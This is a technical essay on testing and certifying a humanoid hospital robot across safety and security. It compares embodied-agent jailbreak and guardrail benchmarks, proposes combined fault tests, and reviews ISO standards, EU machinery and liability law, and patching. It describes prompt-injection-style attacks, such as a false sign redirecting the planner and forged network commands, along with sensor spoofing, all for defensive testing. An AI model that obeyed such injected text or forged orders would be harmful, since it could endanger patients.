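Security checks can also delay a reflex. Authentication usually takes far less than 1 ms, but reconnecting can take much longer. In the stopping example, a delay of 0.1 s would make the robot stop 0.2 m from the patient instead of 0.3 m. The sensors, filter and brakes should therefore form a local loop, and only commands that make the robot less cautious should wait for a remote check.

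### An order of priority for the hospital robot

The developers of Auto GCAS ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. It may seem odd to put collisions last in a system meant to prevent them, but Hobbs and colleagues say that this order was critical to its acceptance. A hospital robot needs a different order, because it moves among people who have not agreed to take any risk:

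1. Keep its balance, and keep hold of anyone it is supporting.
2. Avoid hitting or crushing anyone.
3. Let people nearby stop it or get free.
4. Reject commands from doubtful sources.
5. Finish the delivery.

Keeping balance takes priority over avoiding a bump because a falling robot is likely to hurt someone more than a bump would. The robot should still choose the gentlest step that keeps it upright. In the third rule, "stopping" means reaching a safe state, not cutting the power.

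Suppose the robot is taking medicine to Station 101 when a patient stumbles and grabs its arm. At the same moment, a hidden loudspeaker announces a fire, and an unknown device on the network orders the robot to walk backwards. The robot plants both feet, holds the arm steady and ignores the order. It disconnects from the network, turns on its light and calls for help through its own loudspeaker. A nurse takes the patient's weight and presses the release, and the robot loosens its grip. The medicine is late, so the nurse carries it the rest of the way.

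The order works less well if the fire is real. The robot would hold the patient in a smoky corridor until someone came, because it can't determine whether the patient could walk away alone. The hospital should have it immediately alert a second person and ask the patient whether they can stand. A clear "let go" from the patient should then outweigh the first rule, provided the joint sensors show that the patient is no longer leaning on the arm.

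The robot's software cannot reliably limit the arm's grip if an intruder has altered the firmware in the motor controllers, because the motors could then squeeze harder than the software orders. The arm needs both a hardware limit on motor current and a release that works without the motor controllers. Feng and colleagues propose measuring recoverability by how often and how quickly fallback routines succeed after engineers inject a fault. A squeezing arm would be a good fault to include.

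## Testing the whole stack

A robot arm that squeezes too hard would test the safeguards closest to the motors. A test of the whole stack would combine that fault with a problem elsewhere, such as a false sign or a lost connection, and follow the robot until it resumed work, which none of the tests compared here does.

### What current tests cover

Most tests of the whole stack take place in a simulated home. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine planning agents on a mixture of hazardous and safe household tasks in the AI2-THOR simulator. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulator, kept the planner fixed and compared six guardrails, including RoboGuard, under five jailbreak attacks. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested separately whether models misread safety rules, write unsafe plans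 or carry out tasks unsafely.

*RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows models a picture of a robot's surroundings with a harmful or harmless goal, instead of using a simulator. The models can answer only "okay" or "deny". *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of the five tests and covers permissions, changing conditions, recovery from faults, software upgrades and orders from a human supervisor.

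| Test | Size | Best result | Worst result | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench | 450 hazardous and 300 safe tasks | One agent refused 10% of detailed hazardous tasks | Six agents refused none | None |
| Wang and colleagues | 300 hazardous and 300 safe instructions | Hazard in 5.75% of attacks (RoboSafe) | Hazard in 35.55% (AgentSpec), or 47.74% with no guardrail | None |
| SENTINEL | 211 tasks in AI2-THOR | 51.7% of runs safe and successful (GPT-5.5) | 11.1% (Claude Sonnet 4) | One arm, in a case study |
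| RoboJailBench | 590 images, each with two goals | 98.3% of harmful goals refused (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 88.4% (Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6) | None |
| EmbodiedGovBench | 125 scenarios | Score of 0.944 out of 1 | 0.577 | None |

The rows are not comparable. The SafeAgentBench results are out of date because they come from GPT-4 and open models of that period. RoboJailBench used newer models, but judging one picture and one sentence is easier than working through a task. The table shows its refusal rates for plain requests, and under attack the Gemini model's average refusal rate fell to between 40% and 83%, depending on the set of images. In EmbodiedGovBench, the winning system was an ordinary planner with added checks that closely match what the benchmark measures, so its high score is unsurprising.

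A safe plan may still lead to an unsafe run. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes a benchmark with 1,350 hazardous tasks in which many agents perceived a hazard but failed to plan and act safely. In SENTINEL, 86.9% of GPT-5.5's plans were safe and successful, compared with 51.7% of its runs. However, the plans were for a different simulator, so the difference does not measure how much goes wrong between planning and moving.

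EmbodiedGovBench comes closest to a joint test. About 30% of its drift and recovery scenarios contain two faults in sequence. No test in the table combines a misleading instruction with a false sensor reading, or a network intrusion with either. None includes a bystander who reacts to the robot or uses a robot that has to keep its balance. Shi and colleagues combined false tilt data with misleading speed commands on a real four-legged robot, but the robot had no language planner.

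### What to measure

A joint test of the hospital robot should record:

- how far the fault spread, meaning the last component whose output differed from a normal run
- which safeguard stopped it
- the physical result, such as a fall, the peak contact force or the smallest distance to a person
- the time from the start of the fault to a safe state
- whether the robot recovered without anyone resetting it
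- how much useful work it completed.

The spread is the hardest to measure because even two normal runs differ slightly. Engineers have to repeat the normal run until they know how much variation to expect. They should also record what each safeguard received. Yeke and colleagues found that RoboGuard sometimes dropped words such as "boiling" or "violently" when it translated a request into a plan, which made the request look milder.

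Counting blocked attacks is a poor substitute for measuring physical outcomes. In the test by Wang and colleagues, RoboGuard did not intervene in 82% of attacks, yet only 24% ended in a hazard, half the rate without a guardrail. The researchers attribute the lower hazard rate to RoboGuard's ability to make the planner try again, but this is hard to reconcile with their definition of the 82% as cases in which it never intervened.

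Response times can mislead even more. Two of the four systems in EmbodiedGovBench never detected the supervisor's orders, and the benchmark recorded their response time as zero, the best possible value. Both systems also completed every task in those scenarios. A joint test should record a missing response as "never" and should not count work the robot did after someone told it to stop.

The recovery scores have a similar weakness. All four systems scored at least 0.997 out of 1, although none completed more than 48% of the tasks in the recovery scenarios. The score rewards handling a fault locally without breaking rules, so a robot can score well by blindly trying again. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that these scenarios were not demanding enough. Feng and colleagues suggest measuring part of the response more physically, by the delay before a hardware interlock acts.

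Tests should also separately measure how much useful work the robot completes. RoboSafe prevented the most hazards in the guardrail comparison, but it also blocked 91% of safe instructions. The robot completed 11% of its safe tasks with RoboSafe and 65% with no guardrail.

Combining the measures into one score hides such differences. RoboJailBench uses the harmonic mean of security *S* and usefulness *U*:

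2*SU*/(*S* + *U*).

If *S* is the share of attacks that caused no hazard and *U* is the share of safe tasks completed, RoboSafe scores 20% and the robot with no guardrail scores 58%. A hospital should accept neither robot, and the separate values of *S* and *U* show why.

Test results also depend on how outcomes are judged. When Zhan and colleagues had a language model look for safety violations in recorded runs, it missed or misidentified the problem in nearly 83% of the unsafe runs. SafeAgentBench and the guardrail comparison also use language models to judge some outcomes, so their hazard rates may be too low. On a physical robot, force sensors and cameras can show in most cases whether a run was unsafe.

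### How many runs a joint test needs

Suppose engineers choose four conditions, one of them normal, for each of four channels: language, sensors, network and people. This gives 4⁴ = 256 combinations.

They can cover every pair of conditions with far fewer runs. There are six pairs of channels, each with 16 pairs of conditions, which makes 96 pairs of conditions in total. Each run covers six of them, so at least 16 runs are needed, and the design below shows that 16 are enough. The row gives the language condition, the column gives the sensor condition, and the cell gives the conditions for the other two channels.

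| | Normal sensors | Dirty LiDAR lens | Drifting gyroscope | False LiDAR obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal request | Normal network, clear corridor | Slow network, person steps out | Lost network, conflicting orders | Forged commands, grabbed arm |
| Ambiguous request | Slow network, conflicting orders | Normal network, grabbed arm | Forged commands, clear corridor | Lost network, person steps out |
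| False sign | Lost network, grabbed arm | Forged commands, conflicting orders | Normal network, person steps out | Slow network, clear corridor |
| Jailbreak | Forged commands, person steps out | Lost network, clear corridor | Slow network, grabbed arm | Normal network, conflicting orders |

By the same reasoning, covering every triple takes at least 64 runs, and a design of that size exists. The 16 runs cover only a quarter of the triples. For example, they never combine a false sign, forged commands and a grabbed arm, so they would miss a failure that needs all three.

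Each combination needs repeated runs, because a robot may fall on one attempt and stay upright on the next. If a combination causes a fall in 10% of attempts, testers need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

| Coverage | Combinations | Runs with 29 attempts each | Time at 10 minutes a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 16 | 464 | 77 hours |
| Every triple | 64 | 1,856 | 309 hours |
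| Everything | 256 | 7,424 | 1,237 hours |

In the 16-run design, every run except the normal one has at least three things wrong at once, so a failure is hard to explain. Adding twelve combinations, each with a single problem, would help.

One problem can also prevent another from having any effect. The hospital robot's planner runs in the cloud, so if the network fails first, the planner never receives the text of the false sign. The test design still counts that pair as covered, even though the robot never faced both problems. The robot does face both if the network fails just after the planner has read the sign.

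The 256 combinations don't capture these differences in order. If each abnormal condition starts at its own moment, there are 2,713 possible sequences, even with the time between events held fixed. Running each combination with its conditions in one order and then in reverse covers both orders of every pair and only doubles the work. It still misses failures that depend on the order of three events or on a specific gap between events, such as exactly half a second.

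Engineers should also test the whole design with the same safeguards working separately, without the shared record. Otherwise they cannot tell whether the unified stack is better. More information does not always help a safeguard. When Wang and colleagues gave one guardrail, Llama Guard 3 Vision, the camera image as well as the text of the plan, the share of attacks that ended in a hazard rose from 21% to 34%.

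### One test from start to recovery

One test run combines a false sign, a drifting gyroscope, a normal network and a person who steps out. The robot is carrying medicine to Station 101 when its camera records a notice redirecting packages to Station 103, as in Chepuri and Srivastava's scenario. It slows from 0.9 to 0.3 m/s. A few seconds later, engineers add a false backward tilt of 1° a second to the gyroscope's readings, and the balance controller leans the body forwards in response.

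The sensor monitor raises an alarm after 0.8 seconds, when the centre of mass is about 1 cm too far forward. At that moment, a dummy on rails slides into the corridor 1.25 m ahead. These numbers are invented, and the table describes what a working stack should do.

| Safeguard | Information it receives | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance labels | Text from the camera | Mark the new destination as untrusted |
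| Authorisation gate | A plan to go to Station 103 | Rejects the plan and asks the operator |
| Sensor monitor | Gyroscope data that do not fit the pressure under the feet | Marks the gyroscope as doubtful and switches to the backup controller |
| Backup controller | Tilt from a separate inertial sensor | Takes a short step forwards and plants both feet |
| Safety filter | The distance to the dummy and the balance warning | Allows the step but no further approach |
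| Shared record | Both warnings and their sources | Keeps them separate, because the camera and gyroscope have different causes of error |
| Operator | The robot's question | Confirms that Station 101 is open |

In the pendulum model, the robot has to place its foot about 10 cm ahead to come to rest, which takes it slightly inside the 1.2 m limit for approaching people. A filter that received only the distance might block the step. After a half-second delay, the robot would need to step about 50 cm and might fall towards the dummy. Separate tests of the gyroscope and the approach limit would miss this conflict between keeping balance and keeping distance.

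If the stack works, the robot keeps to its route even though the sign affects its plan, and it doesn't fall even though the drift affects its joints. It reaches a safe state about two seconds after the drift begins, without touching the dummy. It then checks the separate inertial sensor while standing still and returns control to the main controller, which uses that sensor instead of the gyroscope. Once the dummy has moved away, the robot walks the last 60 m at 0.3 m/s. This takes 200 seconds instead of 67, so the medicine arrives at least two minutes late, but nobody has to reset the robot.

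The false sign makes this run safer because it slows the robot down. At 0.9 m/s, the robot would need a step of about 28 cm instead of 10 cm. Engineers should therefore repeat the run without the sign, even if the robot passes this one.

### Why simulation can flatter a stack

A simulator can pause the world while a language model computes its answer. RoboSafe's checks took almost 23 seconds per task on average, long enough for a real patient to walk the length of a corridor. Zhan and colleagues left out safety rules with time limits because current household simulators do not represent time accurately enough. These simulators cannot show whether a robot would turn off a stove within ten seconds, or whether a warning would reach the balance controller before the robot fell.

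Simulated contact is also simpler than real contact. AI2-THOR has no "wet" state, so a robot can spill water without making the floor slippery. In SafeAgentBench, pouring just means turning the held object upside down. Testers can learn little from this kind of household simulator about how a padded arm presses on a fragile wrist, or how a shoe slides under a robot's foot. Simulators can also make a robot look worse than it is. Yin and colleagues report that unstable physics can cause collisions even when the plan is sound.

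Resets may do more than any other part of simulated testing to make a stack look safer than it is. After a simulated fall, the software puts the robot back on its feet with full batteries and undamaged joints. In a hospital, someone has to lift the heavy robot, check it for damage and decide whether to trust its sensors again. A reset can also erase a poisoned memory or a faulty calibration that would have caused the next accident. Testing recovery therefore requires running several deliveries in a row without a reset.

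SENTINEL's case study does little to close this gap. A Franka arm carried out a safe and an unsafe plan for heating food in a microwave that already contained an aluminium can, and the unsafe plan broke the same rule on the arm as in the simulator. But Zhan and colleagues explain that the results match because the arm and the simulator followed the same plan, so the match is not evidence that simulated movements predict real ones.

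### Testing on hardware without endangering people

Engineers can test with realistic timing before the physical robot moves by connecting its real computers and network to a simulated body. The language planner, the gates and the controller then have to meet their real deadlines, and a fall damages nothing. This setup also makes it practical to try all 256 combinations and choose the worst ones to test on the physical robot.

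The physical robot can then walk in a closed room with a padded floor, attached to an overhead frame by a slack line. The line must be able to catch the robot without help from the stack, even after an emergency stop. If the line takes any weight, the run counts as a fall. Stopping the run just before a fall, as Shi and colleagues did, provides no data on whether the robot could have recovered.

Dummies with force sensors can take the place of patients, and a motorised cable can pull the robot's arm. Volunteers can still give conflicting orders or hold up signs from behind a strong transparent screen. Engineers studying how people react at close range should use a slow robot with no injected faults and keep someone ready to intervene. Those trials cannot show how a frightened patient would react to a robot losing its balance.

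To simulate sensor attacks, engineers can add false values in software instead of aiming sound or lasers at a moving robot. They can cap the size of the error and remove it as soon as the line tightens. They can test separately, with only the sensor on a bench, whether a physical signal could produce the same error. They should run network attacks on an isolated copy of the hospital's system with its own keys, so that a forged command cannot reach a robot on a ward.

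## Standards and the case for certifying the stack

An assessor would have to compare such test results with several standards and laws, because none of the main ones covers the whole stack. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, says in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* that companies have little choice once customers or regulators demand certification.

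### Which robot standards fit the hospital robot

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO (2025) revised for the first time since 2011. The new edition requires cyber security only as far as it affects robot safety. It also absorbs most of ISO/TS 15066, the source of the contact limits. It drops the term "collaborative robot" because safety near people depends on the application. The same arm may be safe holding a sponge and dangerous holding a scalpel. The standard is for workplaces closed to the public and excludes healthcare and service robots, so it does not cover the hospital robot.

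ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, fits better. Its second edition was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. According to ISO, the draft covers physical contact and functional safety but not medical applications. It probably applies to a robot that delivers samples but perhaps not to one that helps patients out of bed as part of their treatment.

A third standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover robots that can fall when they lose power. Franklin explains that ISO defined this group by balance because the industry can't agree on what counts as a humanoid. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and hope to publish it around May 2028. The original proposal, on the website of the British standards body BSI, says that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a moving robot and that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines. Work on a European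 version began in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*.

However, the committee draft applies only where public access is restricted or not allowed. It also excludes specific hygiene requirements, and ISO points to standards such as ISO 13482 for other settings. Two-legged robots on hospital wards may therefore still lack a dedicated standard after 2028.

American standards also concentrate on industry. OEM Magazine reported that the United States and Canada would adopt the new ISO 10218 as national standards. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) describes R15.08-3, which sets out the duties of companies that use mobile robots in factories. In China, Shanghai industry groups issued guidelines for humanoids in 2024 that call for risk warnings and emergency response, but compliance is voluntary.

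Three general standards fill some of the gaps. IEC 61508 is the basic standard for functional safety, IEC 62443 covers industrial cyber security, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives guidance on using AI in safety functions. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no binding requirements, and it is mainly about functional safety, not attacks. Feng and colleagues therefore overstate its role when they describe it as formalising the convergence of safety and security. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, to turn the guidance into requirements.

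### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, comes closest to covering all three domains. According to IBF Solutions, it applies from 20 January 2027. Control systems must withstand faults, human errors and "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". Makers must protect safety-critical software and data from accidental or deliberate corruption, and the machine must record changes to its software. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must respond to people appropriately and explain their planned actions to operators, but need not explain them to patients.

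The regulation's rules on stopping also suit a robot that needs power to balance. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, and it may trigger protective movements, such as finishing a step. If a stop leaves the motors powered, the machine must monitor and maintain the stop.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, except some with their own rules, such as medical devices. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers to start reporting actively exploited vulnerabilities on 11 September 2026 and to meet its main duties, including security updates, from 11 December 2027.

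The AI Act now affects robots less directly. The European Union amended it with the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, explains that most of the Act's high-risk provisions no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission has to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

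A robot that goes on sale in early 2027 may therefore have to meet the rules on corruption more than a year before the new AI requirements apply. Before the amendment passed, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and scientific knowledge where harmonised standards were missing.

The World Economic Forum's *AI is interacting with the real world* counts more than 30 safety and security standards for such machines, most of them written for predictable systems without AI. The table shows what these standards don't cover for the hospital robot.

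| Part of the stack | Closest rules | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Language planner and plan gate | AI requirements due by August 2028 | Plans that are safe but that nobody authorised |
| Sensors and state estimation | IEC 61508, Machinery Regulation | How large a false signal the robot must withstand |
| Balance | ISO 25785-1, in industry | Falls among patients |
| Contact with people | ISO 13482 | Limits suited to frail patients |
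| Network, firmware and updates | Cyber Resilience Act, IEC 62443 | Effects of security delays on balance |
| Dealings with people | Machinery Regulation | Conflicting orders and manipulation |
| Shared record and joint response | No dedicated rule | How to test and approve them |

The final text of ISO 13482 may narrow the gaps on balance and contact.

### Why the methods fit together poorly

Functional safety engineers estimate how often hardware will fail at random. For example, Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that all 47 safety functions of its MR-1 arm were certified to "performance level d", which requires each function to have less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing dangerously in any hour. If a hospital group ran 100 robots for 4,000 hours each per year, it could expect fewer than 0.4 dangerous failures of a given function per year.

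This estimate doesn't cover attacks, because an attacker can choose when to act. Suppose a safety filter is unavailable for one second in every 1,000 while its sensor recalibrates. If a person steps out at a random moment, the chance that the filter is unavailable is 0.1%. An attacker who can tell when recalibration starts can push a trolley into the robot's path during that second, so the filter is unavailable in every attempt instead of one in 1,000. A flaw in shared software could also affect all 100 robots on the same afternoon.

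IEC 62443 grades protection by the attacker's skill and resources, from casual misuse to attacks by well-funded specialists. This is sensible, but it doesn't give engineers a failure rate they could multiply by the hardware's.

A learned model causes a different problem, because its failure rate depends on what it encounters. A detector that misses one person in 10,000 in the maker's tests may miss one in 100 on a ward full of wheelchairs. To show in the hospital itself, with 95% confidence, that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours, engineers would need about 3 million hours without one. At 4,000 hours a year, that would take one robot 750 years or the fleet of 100 robots seven and a half years, and engineers would have to start over with each new version of the model.

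For ordinary software, IEC 61508 relies largely on a disciplined development process, because software doesn't wear out. The process catches mistakes in a written specification, but nobody can write a complete specification of what a person looks like.

### An assurance case for the hospital robot

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. It can include proofs, test results and failure rates without forcing them into one number. The top claim for the hospital robot could be:

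*On these wards, with this software version and trained staff, the robot's risk to people is acceptably low, even if someone attacks it.*

The table sets out the claims that would support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber security: an intruder cannot make the motors exceed their hardware limits | Attempted break-ins by specialists, signed firmware, a bench test of the limits | Flaws that nobody has found |
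| Physical robustness: after any listed fault, the robot reaches a safe state | Proof of the safety filter, falls into a harness, tests with false sensor data | Faults missing from the list |
| Social interaction: the robot obeys the right people and does not crowd or frighten patients | Trials with staff and volunteers, detection rates for each group | Volunteers who differ from patients |
| Independence: no single fault or intrusion defeats two safeguards that the case counts separately | A list of shared parts, faults injected into each one | Hidden links, such as shared training data |
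| Compatible responses: no safeguard's response creates a hazard in another domain | Combined tests, including changes in the order of events | Untested combinations |

STPA-Sec can supply the list of losses behind these claims. Each claim also needs an owner and a condition that would make it invalid, such as a new skill or a different floor.

The last claim is the weakest. Engineers can test a firewall or a motor limit on its own, but even the 16-run design leaves three-quarters of the possible triples untested. If engineers are 95% confident in each of the other claims but only 60% confident in this one, their confidence that all the claims hold cannot exceed 60%, even after another month of work on the firewall.

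An assurance case can also give false comfort. A British inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006, which killed 14 people, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, partly because those involved assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. The hospital should therefore pay someone outside the project to look for reasons each claim might be false.

### An urgent patch for certified software

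A certificate applies to a particular version of the software, but a security flaw may require a new version within days. The patch can itself be dangerous. Suppose the balance controller needs 0.8 ms of each 1 ms cycle, and a stronger security check adds 0.3 ms. The robot is better protected against forged commands, but it misses every deadline and may fall.

Waiting can be worse. Suppose that a published flaw gives attackers a 0.2% chance of success each day, and that full recertification takes 60 days. The chance of a successful attack in that time is

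1 − 0.998⁶⁰ ≈ 11%.

If the hospital instead installs the patch after two days of automated tests, the chance of an attack before installation is about 0.4%. A 1% chance that the patch contains an equally harmful fault would bring the total risk to about 1.4%. With these invented numbers, early patching is the better choice unless the chance of such a fault exceeds about 11%.

There are three main ways to handle the certificate.

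| Approach | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full recertification | An assessor checks the whole robot again | The robot stays vulnerable or out of service for weeks |
| Small certified core | Other software can change without affecting the core | Patches to the core still need assessment, and it cannot judge whether a delivery is correct |
| Pre-approved changes | The maker can release a patch as soon as it passes agreed tests | Some flaws need a change that nobody planned for |

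A certified core would contain the safety filter, the backup controller and the hardware limits, all on a separate computer. The UniBLEed attacks on the Unitree G1 entered through a chatbot service and the Wi-Fi setup, which have nothing to do with balance. With a separate core, the maker could have patched both without changing certified software. But the core's safety proof still relies on assumptions about the other programs. If it assumes a top speed of 0.9 m/s, an update that lets the robot walk faster needs a new assessment.

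For a pre-approved change, the maker and the assessor agree in advance on what may change, which tests the change must pass and when to withdraw it. The law is compatible with this approach. The Machinery Regulation defines a "substantial modification" as one that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and that requires certain new protective measures. An ordinary security patch is therefore unlikely to count. US medical-device law goes further and lets the regulator approve a plan for future changes together with the device.

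The best arrangement combines a certified core with pre-approved changes to everything else, and reserves full recertification for new skills and major changes to the core. If a patch fails, returning to the old version restores the flaw the patch was meant to fix. The robot should then work only at low speed under supervision, without its network connection, or stay at its dock.

Some rules may discourage makers from improving existing designs. For high-risk AI systems that remain directly under the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus lets makers keep selling a design that was on the market before the new rules apply, but they must comply fully if they change it significantly. Whether robot makers will face the same incentive depends on the requirements that the Commission adds to the Machinery Regulation.

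### Separate certificates or a joint assessment

The industry already certifies cyber security and functional safety separately. In February 2026, the testing company SGS verified that Dobot's CR 30H robots met the cyber security requirements of ISO 10218-1. The assessment included access control, communications and software updates. That same month, Mantis announced a functional safety certificate from SGS's Finnish subsidiary. Both accounts are press releases, and neither describes a test that combined an attack with a physical fault.

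Separate certification has advantages. A cryptographer and an expert on falls can each examine what they know best, and each assessor has a clear duty. A proof about a motor limit stays short because it doesn't have to cover language models. When the Wi-Fi software changes, nobody has to repeat the tests of the padding on the arm. A joint assessment could also become too large for any one person to understand.

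Supporters of joint assessment reply that separate certificates can miss some causes of accidents. Feng and colleagues argue that assessing cyber security and functional safety in isolation can miss risks from interactions among software, sensors and motors. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, found that most concentrated on physical safety, and called for work across the domains. *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026), a Robot Report article sponsored by the security company VicOne, calls for assurance that also covers attacks and continues throughout the robot's life.

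Two valid certificates can conflict. For example, the safety assessor might approve the filter on the condition that position data are never more than 0.1 s old, while the security assessor approves a connection that may take 0.5 s to re-establish. If the filter gets its position data over that connection, a robot walking at 0.9 m/s can travel 45 cm on old data.

Neither assessor made a mistake, so stricter separate certificates would not necessarily help. Each certificate should list the conditions it depends on, with numbers, and a joint assessor should check that the other certificates guarantee them. That assessor would also run the combined tests. This approach would keep most of the proofs short and limit the joint work to the connections between domains. It would still miss any condition nobody thought to write down, which is a good reason to include some surprise tests.

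### Who answers when the failure crosses companies

Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer is whoever makes a machine, or has it made, and markets it under their own name. The robot maker is therefore responsible for the whole robot, even if it bought the language planner from another company. A hospital that makes a substantial modification to the robot takes on the manufacturer's duties.

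Suppose the model supplier updates the cloud planner without notice, and the new version accepts a false sign as an order. A flaw in the plan gate lets the order through. The maker released a patch three months ago, but the hospital has not installed it. The robot walks into a closed ward and knocks over a patient.

| Party | Duty | Failure in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | Test the whole robot and limit what the planner can do | Sold a robot with a faulty gate and let an untested model control it |
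| Model supplier | Announce changes and known weaknesses | Changed the model without notice |
| Hospital | Install patches, train staff and restrict the robot when a safeguard is faulty | Left the patch uninstalled |

All three contributed, but the patient should not have to work out their shares before receiving compensation. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. A hacker's involvement does not reduce a company's liability to the patient if a defect in its product also contributed. The hospital's liability depends mainly on national law.

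The robot maker should normally be held responsible first, because it chose the components and is best placed to test them together. It can then recover part of the cost from the other parties. But a small maker may have little power to negotiate with a large model supplier, whose standard contract may exclude such claims. The maker should therefore use a fixed version of the model and test each new version before it reaches a robot. If the supplier won't offer a fixed version, the maker should not let that model plan movements near patients.

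The hospital's contract should also state how quickly it must install patches, who may switch the robot off, and whom staff should call at night. The audit log can show which versions were running and who approved the order, provided all three parties can read it after an accident.
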